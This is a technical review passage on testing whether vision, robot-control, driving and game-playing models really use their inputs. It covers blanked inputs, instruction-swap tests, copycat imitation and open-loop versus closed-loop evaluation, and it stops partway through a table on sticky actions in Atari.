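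Training raised the blind model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos. The benchmark's answers had many patterns the model could learn without seeing the videos. For example, the answer to more than half the counting questions was "2". An ordinary blind test, with no training, barely distinguished VSI-Bench from MMStar, whose designers had chosen questions that require vision. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar. Training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

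A model can also succeed without an input by using general knowledge, which this method is not designed to detect. On MMMU, a benchmark of academic questions, training the small model on the test barely changed its score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Designers therefore also need to run an ordinary blind test.

A video model can appear to have better spatial understanding when it has mostly learned patterns in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it.

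### What to put in place of the missing input

Most networks expect an input of a fixed size, so a tester who removes something usually has to put something else in its place. There are four common choices:

| Replacement | Example for a camera | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A black image | May be unlike anything in training |
| Average | The mean of many normal images | May match no real scene |
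| Noise | Random speckles added to the image | May leave some of the information intact |
| Another case | An image from a different episode | Gives the model false information |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a value can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing adds misleading information, which can make the model act as if it were in a different situation or disrupt it with a combination of values that did not occur in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needed the original value. If several replacements contain no information about the current case, the one that does the least harm gives the best estimate, because the extra harm from the others must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore search for the fixed value that does the least harm. They developed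 the method for the internal parts of networks, but the same reasoning applies to inputs.

Blanking out part of an input can cause errors even when that part is unimportant. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this missingness bias. It found that covering a small part of a picture, no matter which part, could make an image classifier choose the wrong label, apparently because the classifier responded to the pattern of covered patches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a randomly masked picture that a classifier labelled "crossword puzzle", and warns that filling gaps with an average colour does not necessarily remove information.

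Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Someone who took this result at face value would conclude that the classifier had relied on those parts.

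They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer before and after the blanking. If *p* is the share of normal scans that receive a given answer and *q* is the share of blanked scans that do, the bias is Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*), summed over all answers. For example, if the classifier answers "tumour" for half of the normal scans but only a tenth of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. This is a fault only if the tumours remain visible, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the blanks cover them.

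### Black and frozen robot cameras

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, show how much the choice of replacement matters for robots. Their simulated arm had one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. The researchers either turned one camera's image black or froze it at the first frame. In other trials, once the software detected the fault, it replaced the network's encoding of the faulty image with the average encoding of normal images. With both cameras working, π0.5 succeeded in about 95% of episodes on the LIBERO Spatial tasks. With a fault from the start, it did as follows, over 150 episodes for each figure:

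| Fault | Faulty image left in place | Average encoding used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 6.0% | 68.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 26.0% |

A tester who used only black images would blame the missing view of the scene for a loss of about 72 percentage points. But the average encoding contained no current view of the scene either, and it restored 42 of those points. Most of the apparent dependence on the scene camera was therefore a reaction to the black image. (Testers who blank the cameras of driving planners face the same problem.)

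The frozen image looked natural and did even more harm, because it kept showing the arm where it had started. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. With a frozen wrist camera, the arm at first moved much as it normally would, then in unrelated directions as the image became outdated. The success rate also does not reflect how badly these attempts failed. π0.5 displaced other objects in 42.7% of episodes with a frozen wrist camera and 5.3% with a black one.

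The average encoding sometimes lowered success more than a black image did. When testers replaced the wrist camera image after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 115 of 150 episodes with the black image but only 76 with the average encoding. Testers therefore have to compare several replacements rather than choose one in advance.

Even if performance drops with every replacement for an input, the task may not require that input. Suh and colleagues trained new versions of π0.5 with one camera blacked out in 20% of the training examples. Success rose from 22% to 94% with the scene camera black, and from 21% to 73% with the wrist camera black. The original policy depended on both cameras, but a policy trained differently could usually succeed without one of them.

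Blanks are also easy to recognise. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten vision-language models to decline when an image was blank or did not belong to the question. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers in 45% to 88% of such cases, and afterwards in 3% to 18%. The trained models no longer answered questions about blank images, so a test that used only blanks would have missed the remaining errors, most of which involved real images of the right kind, such as a different patient's scan.

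### When another input can take over

Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that back each other up. Suppose a warehouse robot has two distance sensors and brakes when either one detects an obstacle. If a tester disconnects either sensor alone, the robot still stops every time, so each sensor seems unnecessary. But with both disconnected, the robot crashes. Retraining the robot without one sensor would be just as misleading, because the other would still be enough.

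One of Suh and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. GR00T can learn the position of its gripper's fingers from the wrist camera or from sensors in its joints. The researchers hid the fingers from the camera image while leaving everything else visible, and tested versions of the policy with and without joint sensing:

| Fingers visible | Joint sensing | Success over 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|
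| Yes | Yes | 96.7% |
| No | Yes | 88.0% |
| Yes | No | 99.3% |
| No | No | 12.7% |

Hiding the fingers lowered success by 9 points when the policy had joint sensing, and leaving out joint sensing did not lower it when the fingers were visible. Removing both lowered success by 84 points. The researchers trained the two versions of the policy separately, once each, so chance in training could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

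To find such backups, testers have to remove inputs in combination, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs have 10 pairs and 31 combinations in all. Testers can also leave two inputs in place and make them conflict. Suh and colleagues gave one camera the current image and the other an image from ten frames earlier, then checked which image better explained π0.5's next movement. Early in the task, the wrist camera's image explained the movement better 77% of the time. While the policy was carrying an object, the scene camera's image explained it better 61.5% of the time.

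## Giving a robot a different instruction in the same scene

A swap test avoids the problems of blank inputs because the new instruction is ordinary. The tester leaves the table unchanged and asks the robot for a different object on it, using words that appeared in the policy's training data.

If a tester asks for the soup and the arm fetches the salad dressing, with both in reach, the tester can't explain this as a reasonable guess or a reaction to odd characters, as they could if the instruction were gibberish. The training data may never have paired that instruction with that scene, but people want robots that take instructions precisely so that they can combine familiar things in new ways.

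### Training and testing on LIBERO

Developers usually start a VLA policy from a vision-language model, trained on images and text, and add a part that outputs movements. They often train the result on recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples. Xie and Alanwar, for instance, used 428 demonstrations of ten tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite. Each demonstration pairs camera images and one written instruction with a series of movements, which the policy learns to reproduce.

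In each test, the policy controls a simulated arm, starting from one of the task's 50 initial states. It outputs a few movements, the arm carries them out, and the policy receives new images and repeats the process. The simulator records a success when the objects meet the task's goal, such as the bowl being on the stove, and a failure if time runs out first.

The policies trained without instructions showed that a policy needs the instruction in the Goal suite but can largely infer the task from the scene in the Object and Spatial suites. Each Object task has its own arrangement of objects, and the Spatial tasks share a single goal but start from different arrangements.

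### Another feasible task in a familiar scene

For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of instructions, the surroundings and the task itself. Their gibberish and missing-object tests were individual demonstrations without counts, as was a related test in which alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing and the arm picked up the soup. The paper's headline result, that policies with over 90% success on LIBERO fell to 0.0%, describes the worst cases. When the researchers moved objects in the Goal scenes, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes, while OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, never succeeded.

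The task change is the part of LIBERO-PRO that works as a swap test. Zhang and colleagues ran it on six publicly released policies that succeed in 86% to 98% of episodes on ordinary LIBERO. With a new instruction in the old scene, the policies succeeded in 5.9% to 29.6% of episodes, and the arm went for the right object first in 14.5% to 44.6%.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such swaps, LIBERO-CF. It has 50 feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes, some involving objects that were only background in training and others involving objects absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it did the scene's original task instead. They also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction.

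| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Did original task instead | Ordinary LIBERO success, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |

Removing an instruction is not enough to test whether a policy follows it. When the instruction named a different task, π0 still did the old task far more often than the new one. Yet its success on ordinary LIBERO fell from 94.2% to 18.5% without an instruction, which made it seem to depend heavily on language. The empty instruction may have disrupted the policy, much as black images disrupted π0.5, while almost any proper sentence let it proceed.

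Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials. With an empty instruction, most grasps were around the object from the original task. With a new instruction, grasps spread over both that object and the requested one, so the instruction had some effect but often not enough to make the robot grasp the requested object.

### Damaging the instruction in six steps

Xie and Alanwar ran OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open-source policy OpenVLA, through 21,350 episodes to see what part of an instruction a policy uses. In the swap tests, they started the robot in the scene for one task and gave it the instruction for another task possible in that scene. They used six versions of each instruction: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words alone, the sentence with its letters replaced at random, and an empty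 string. The simulator checked the goals of all the tasks and recorded which task the robot completed first, to distinguish a robot that completes the wrong task from one that completes none.

The table shows how often the robot completed the task in the new instruction:

| Version of the new instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | π0.5, Goal | OpenVLA-OFT, Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% | 0–1% |
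| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% | 0–1% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% | 0–1% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% | 0–1% |
| Random letters or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% | 0–1% |

In the Goal scene, OpenVLA-OFT needed the instruction to choose the right task. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy did a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It still succeeded in 10% to 13% of episodes, those in which the instruction happened to call for that default. In the Object scenes, the same kind of policy did the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes, even when the instruction clearly named something else in view.

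These results came from policies fine-tuned on one suite each, so the policies, rather than the kinds of scene, could have caused the difference. Xie and Alanwar therefore tested a single policy trained on all four suites, keeping each scene's own task but making the instruction unreadable. The policy succeeded on 10% of the Goal tasks, 82% to 86% of the Spatial tasks and 100% of the Object tasks.

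### Neglect depends on both the policy and the tasks

All three results came from one network with the same learned weights. This policy follows its instructions closely in the Goal scene, so it makes little sense to say that it ignores them. The Object tasks don't make every policy ignore its instructions either, since π0.5 succeeded in only 62% to 72% of episodes on the same tasks when the instructions were unreadable. A claim of neglect therefore needs to specify both the policy and the tasks.

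Results for π0.5 differed between studies. In LIBERO-CF's Object scenes, it did the original task in 66.8% of episodes and the requested one in 5.8%. In Xie and Alanwar's swap tests, the rates were 30% for the original task and 28% for the requested one. The two studies made different requests and probably used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

The order of the suites matches the information bound, but this is a correlation across three suites. Xie and Alanwar tried to test whether the relationship is causal by making the instruction redundant in the Goal scene. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on images with a small coloured square in one corner, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks, and trained a second copy without the squares. The policy trained with the squares could have ignored the instruction and identified the task by the colour.

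When the square and the instruction called for different tasks, the policy still completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the copy trained without squares. With unreadable instructions, it did the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes, so it had hardly learned to use the square. Xie and Alanwar suggest that OpenVLA could already use language before this training, which left little for the square to improve. That is plausible, but the square was also small and the fine-tuning adjusted only a limited set of parameters, which may also have contributed. As in the earlier test with camera angles, redundancy alone did not determine which input the policy would neglect.

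### When the instruction leads to the wrong place

A robot can also respond to a new instruction but still act incorrectly. In LIBERO's Object suite, each task's target object stands at one of two fixed positions during training. Zhang and colleagues chose five scenes in which, given a new request, the arm could go to three places: where the scene's usual target stood, where the requested object had stood in its own training demonstrations, or where the requested object stood now. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

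| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's training location | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

π0 would have passed a test that checked only whether the instruction changed the arm's destination, because the arm never went to the scene's usual target. But it never went to the requested object either, although the object was visible. The instruction sent the arm to a familiar location where something else now stood. π0 ignored the camera's evidence of where the object was. The same failure may also explain some of the 42% of episodes in which Xie and Alanwar's π0.5 completed neither the old task nor the new one.

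The same error appears when the instruction stays the same and the requested object changes places with another. The other five policies closed the gripper at the old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the moved object. π0.5 closed it on the moved object in 42 of 200. (The lower figure of 29, from the experiment that blocked routes inside the network, leaves out tasks in which the object had moved to another object's usual place.)

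π0.5 may well have located the objects it failed to reach. Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly one part of a network's input draws on another. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0, attention did not follow the bottle. Two policies can therefore reach for the same wrong place for different reasons, and their behaviour alone would not show this.

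How far an object has moved also matters. In the Goal scene, π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those moved further. For π0, the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. This fits instruction-conditioned retrieval, in which the instruction selects a familiar movement and vision only adjusts it. A tester who moved objects only slightly could miss the problem.

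### Scenes where vision cannot settle the task

If policies neglect instructions because the scene gives the task away, an obvious response is to train them in scenes that do not. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, did this. They measure how well a set of scenes hides the task by its *scene entropy*, the average uncertainty about the task for someone who knows only the starting scene. If *K*ₛ of the *K* tasks share scene *s*, and every task has equally many demonstrations, then

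*H* = Σ (*K*ₛ/*K*) log₂ *K*ₛ.

RoboFollow has 75 tasks and six starting scenes. Four scenes are each shared by 16 tasks, one by 7 and one by 4, which gives

*H* = (64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.81 + (4/75) × 2 ≈ 3.78 bits.

By the same measure, LIBERO's Goal suite has 3.32 bits, its Long suite 0.2, and its Spatial and Object suites none.

This design did make policies use their instructions. On familiar tasks involving spatial relations, π0.5 scored 99.1% for intent, which measures how often it chose the right object or action, even if it then failed to carry it out. With an empty instruction, it scored 16.0%.

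But using an instruction is not the same as understanding it. Suppose a policy has learned to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". Guo and colleagues tested three variations. They made the red and green balls change places, so that the same words referred to a different block. They left the scene alone but described the original block in a new way, as "the block to the left of the red cylinder". Finally, they changed both the scene and the description. The correct movements all occurred in training. The intent scores were:

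| Policy and type of task | Familiar | Objects change places | New description | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| π0, spatial relations | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| π0.5, object properties | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| π0, object properties | 95.6% | 77.5% | 36.3% | 35.2% |

π0 seems to have learned many sentences as labels for particular movements. Its score of zero after the balls changed places fits the error that Zhang and colleagues found, in which a sentence sends the arm to a remembered location. The 97% success of OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO's Goal scene may therefore show less than it appears to, because a policy can manage ten tasks by telling ten sentences and their paraphrases apart.

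Among the nine policies tested, a low score does not always mean the policy ignored the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT scored only 9.8% for intent on the familiar spatial tasks, so it had not learned them.

A better vision-language model did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in one scene, but the intent score of a policy built on it fell from 67.9% on familiar tasks in that scene to 6.3% after objects changed places.

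### Instructions about how to do a task

An instruction can also specify how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by the green end". In October 2026, *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* tested whether five policies could use this kind of guidance. The researchers collected failed episodes from SIMPLER, another simulated robot benchmark, and had a vision-language model watch each failure and write a correction. Of the 50 corrections they checked by hand, 44 matched what had gone wrong.

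They then reran each failed episode from the same starting state in three ways: with no correction but a new random seed, with the correction, and with a reversed correction that said, for example, "right" instead of "left". A policy that used the advice should have done best with the real correction.

| Policies | Failed episodes | Recovered by retrying | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
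|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general policies | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two designed for better instruction following | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Retrying had an advantage over correction because the corrected episodes kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between real and reversed corrections doesn't have this bias, and none of the five policies did clearly better with the real corrections.

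Task success is a crude measure of whether a robot followed a correction, so the researchers also compared its movements. When the correction was "left" and its reverse was "right", they checked whether the arm moved further left under the first. It did in about 53% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations in which a sentence described the movement in each part of the task. The figure rose to about 84%, while policies that received the same amount of training with ordinary instructions stayed near 53%. The policies could learn to respond to such language, but ordinary training had done little to encourage this.

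This improvement did not extend to three tasks designed so that only the instruction contained a necessary detail, namely which end of a carrot to grasp, which half of a towel to put a spoon on, or which side of a carrot was free of an invisible barrier. Among successful episodes, the policies with the extra training grasped the correct end in 35.3% and chose the correct half of the towel in 44.4%, no better than chance. In the barrier task, every policy went over the barrier in all its successful episodes. The added training sentences had mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned details like these.

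### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

A tester can also hold the instruction fixed and change what the robot sees. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, trained a small VLA policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as "move upward to approach the target". They then kept the instruction and the robot's position the same but either removed the image or replaced it with an unrelated one from the same scene or one from a movement in the opposite direction. They checked 100 predicted movements in each condition.

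| Image | Movements in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The usual one | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another from the same scene | 66% |
| From the opposite movement | 35% |

With the usual image, which typically indicated the correct direction, the policy appeared to follow its instructions almost perfectly. When the image indicated the opposite direction, the policy moved against the instruction more often than with it.

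The policy didn't simply follow the image either, or the last figure would have been close to zero. The instruction and the image may have influenced its movements in opposing ways, or the contradiction may have made them erratic. The conflicting test also lacks a fully clear correct answer, because a robot told to move upward to approach a target can't do both if the image shows the target below. In this respect, asking for another object within reach is a stronger test.

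### Clumsiness, narrow training and simulation

A robot may fail a new task because it didn't understand the instruction or because it can't perform the movement. The overall success rates in LIBERO-PRO don't distinguish between the two. To help separate them, Fang and colleagues also record whether the robot touched the requested object. In their table, π0.5 touched the object in 30.8% of episodes but completed the task in only 13.2%, so poor movement explains part of its low success rate.

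They also removed the object from the original task and repeated the same requests in LIBERO-CF's Spatial scenes. Averaged over three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots could have carried out many of the requests they had failed, but they went for the original object instead. Contact is an imperfect measure. With both objects present, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the original one in 37.1%, so it must have touched both in some episodes, perhaps by accident.

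Other studies reduce the problem in different ways. Zhang and colleagues score the robot on where its gripper first closes, so it gets credit for reaching the right object even if it drops it. Guo and colleagues score intent separately and require only movements that occurred in training. Lin and colleagues score only the direction of movement. In Xie and Alanwar's Object tests, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always completed the scene's original task, which a clumsy robot could not have done.

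A more serious objection is that the LIBERO policies learned one task, or very few, in most scenes, so their failures may reflect this narrow training more than VLA policies in general. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and on zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. The policy could have learned the movement from the extra demonstrations as well as the meaning of the instruction, but the results show that a little variety can help a lot.

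Adding more of the same data helps less. When Guo and colleagues doubled the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50, π0.5's intent score rose from 33.5% to 37.8% on tasks with new descriptions and from 88.4% to 93.6% on familiar tasks. They did not test training with more varied layouts. LIBERO is also not the only source of the problem, since Zhang and colleagues found that π0's attention failed to follow moved objects even before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

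Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Zhou and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar, Zhang and colleagues and the study of how-level instructions tested policies only on simulated robots, while Lin and colleagues' image test compared predicted movements. Fang and colleagues used a real robot arm. They placed three identical cups in a row, and π0.5 touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one. The researchers had deliberately trained it on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and only one with each of the others, so the result shows that neglect can occur outside simulation but not how common it is.

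Guo and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so the new tasks may have been harder. In at least one trial, however, the researchers asked for the red cube and the arm tried to pick up the blue one.

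## Comparing scores on recorded data with behaviour in action

Researchers can also score the same policy in two ways without changing its inputs. In recorded-data evaluation, also called open-loop evaluation, they show the policy each moment of a logged demonstration and compare its action with the demonstrator's. In closed-loop evaluation, they let the policy act, so its actions affect what it observes next. A policy that scores well on the log but badly in action may have relied on a cue that works only in the log.

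Such cues exist because the demonstrator's actions shaped the recorded data. In a log of a well-driven car, the speed reflects what the driver saw and did a second earlier. Once the policy drives, the speed reflects only the policy's earlier choices.

A gap between the two scores can have causes other than neglected inputs. Small errors can carry a policy into situations that no demonstrator encountered, where it may fail even if it uses all its inputs. A gap is therefore a reason to suspect neglect, but further tests are needed to confirm it.

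### Mistaking an effect for a cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two policies that learn to drive by imitating a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered.

In the log, the light is on in almost every frame where the driver brakes, so the first policy can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light can fail to brake even for a pedestrian in plain view. The second policy cannot see the light and has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, so it drives better even though it has less information.

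To test this idea, the researchers added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but when they were run in the tasks, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, the policies given the previous action scored lower in play even though they had lower error on recorded data.

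De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it needed more interventions (2.94 on average against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though these figures varied widely.

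More recordings of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because braking and the light go together in all of them. Switching the light on by hand would show whether the driver brakes in response to it. The researchers trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected situations.

### Repeating the last action

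Many policies can work out from their inputs what the demonstrator has just done. For example, two successive camera images show whether a car is moving. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that such a policy is likely to repeat the previous action if successive actions in the demonstrations are usually similar. They call this the copycat problem.

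Suppose a car's log has ten frames per second, and the car stays stopped in 98% of the frames that follow a stopped frame. An average wait then contains 49 such frames in which the car stays where it is and one in which it starts. Suppose also that the traffic light turns green 0.3 seconds before the human driver moves off. Two policies would compare as follows:

| Policy | Frames that match the driver | Score on the log | Behaviour when driving |
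|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last action | 49 of 50 | 98% | Never starts |
| Starts when the light turns green | 47 of 50 | 94% | Starts 0.3 seconds before the human would |

The copycat policy gets the better score even though it is useless. By the entropy formula used for the red and blue tables, the view of the road can add at most 0.14 bits once we know the car was stopped. An evaluator could expose the copycat by scoring only the frames in which the driver does something new, because it would get all of them wrong and the other policy would get them all right.

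To test whether trained policies behave this way, Wen and colleagues gave policies two successive observations in six simulated tasks, such as hopping and walking. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the policies' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. In the hopping task, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the policy and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. Some policies that were meant to make a robot run never got it moving.

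A learned policy could also be more predictable because it leaves out random variation in the demonstrator's actions. But the more predictable policies tended to earn lower rewards, and discouraging repetition helped. The researchers trained a network to discard information about the previous action, except what it shared with the next action. In the hopping task, this increased the policy's error on recorded actions about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but raised its average reward from 293 to 683. Removing the earlier observation would have been a poor remedy, because policies did better with that observation in five of the six tasks.

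The same problem affects policies that drive from camera images. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, describe a car that brakes late or not at all when a pedestrian appears. They point out that such policies also have low error on held-out recordings, so the failure is not overfitting. To fix it, they train the part of the network that handles earlier images to predict how the action will change, a task for which remembering the previous action is little help.

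### The same history with a new goal

Studies of copycat driving have often reused the original recordings, in which a car's future path depends heavily on its earlier motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a benchmark that breaks this link. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's driving data, kept the first second of each, and added other goals the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or continuing straight, which gave about 9,100 combinations of history and goal. In simulation, a planner based on MTR, a leading model for predicting vehicle paths, reached 51% of the original goals but only 21% of those in the larger set.

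The drop looks like copying, but the paper lists MTR's inputs as past movements and a map, so MTR had no goal to disregard. If the larger set includes all the original goals, they make up about 43% of it, and reaching half of them would account for the whole 21%.

The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which they used whichever of MTR's six predicted paths came closest to the goal. The planner reached 31% of the goals, so probably none of the six paths was suitable in many runs. A version that received the goal and also learned by trial and error reached 50%, but it collided in 22% of runs instead of 16% and left the road in 27% instead of 9%.

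### Planning a drive with blank cameras

Many driving planners receive the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate directly, so they don't have to infer its motion from images. This information is called the ego status. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, studied how planners use it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. A common score on nuScenes is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

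The researchers altered the inputs of a planner called VAD and compared it with Ego-MLP, a small network that received the ego status and a driving command but no images:

| Planner and input | Distance from human path | Paths with a collision | Paths that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank cameras | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
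| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its average distance from the human path grew by only 9 centimetres. Blanking an input tends to exaggerate how much a policy depends on it, so this small effect is fairly convincing evidence that VAD's planning depends little on the images. When the researchers set the speed reading to 100 metres per second, the plan was wrong by 113, 206 and 306 metres after one, two and three seconds, roughly the distances a car would travel at that speed, although the cameras still showed ordinary traffic.

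These results arise partly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where continuing as before is usually enough. The choice of score also matters. When the cameras were blank, collisions and contact with the road's edge both rose by at least half, but the average distance largely hid this. The researchers did not let these planners drive, so the experiment shows more about what the benchmark rewarded than about how VAD would behave on a road.

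### What later driving benchmarks changed

The designers of *NAVSIM* (2024) removed most scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. They also stopped scoring plans by their distance from the human path. Instead, they simulate each plan for four seconds and calculate

score = *N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) / 12,

where *N* stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, *D* for staying on the drivable area, *T* for keeping a safe time from collision, *C* for comfort and *P* for progress. Because *N* and *D* multiply the rest, a serious crash or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. A model with only the ego status scored 65.6 out of 100, and the designers concluded that this information was not enough for competitive results.

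But a planner in NAVSIM still plans only once, from a recorded moment, and the other cars do not react to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats NAVSIM as recorded-data evaluation with better scoring. A second version of NAVSIM added reactive traffic and a second round of planning from computer-generated views. Bench2Drive goes further by having the planner drive 220 complete routes in a simulator, with new images after every step.

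Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared planners' published scores in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Among seven planners, distance from the human path had no significant correlation with driving performance in Bench2Drive, and the planner closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score predicted the ranking of eight planners much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Still, a cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM came fifth on Bench2Drive, which the researchers attribute to its slow driving.

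A strong correlation among planners that receive camera images doesn't show that a planner needs those images to score well. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. This information could include the layout of the road and how busy it usually was, but not the current positions of other cars. The planner scored 93.7 on NAVSIM with cameras, 91.1 with stored information, and 72.9 with neither.

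The human driver's reactions helped make this possible. In most of the examined cases where the planner stopped at a red light or crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began. The planner only had to continue braking, and its memory of the crosswalk was a cue to do so. It also drove more slowly where dense traffic was likely, which avoided collisions during the four seconds but reduced its progress.

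Replacing the cameras with memories lowered the score much more on Bench2Drive, where the routes are longer and the car's initial motion gives no such clue. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a planner responds to traffic. The result does not imply that the original planner ignores its cameras, because Löwens and colleagues retrained it to use memories.

### Memorised moves in Atari games

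Running an agent does not always reveal that it ignores its inputs. The Arcade Learning Environment is a standard set of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. These games had no source of randomness, so the same moves almost always led to the same result. An agent could therefore succeed by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It follows the best sequence of moves it has found so far and occasionally tries a random move to find a better sequence. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

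To expose such agents, they introduced sticky actions. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence with ten changes of action would then go exactly to plan only about 6% of the time. The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its moves from the screen:

| Game | Brute, ordinary game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary game | DQN, sticky actions |
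|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

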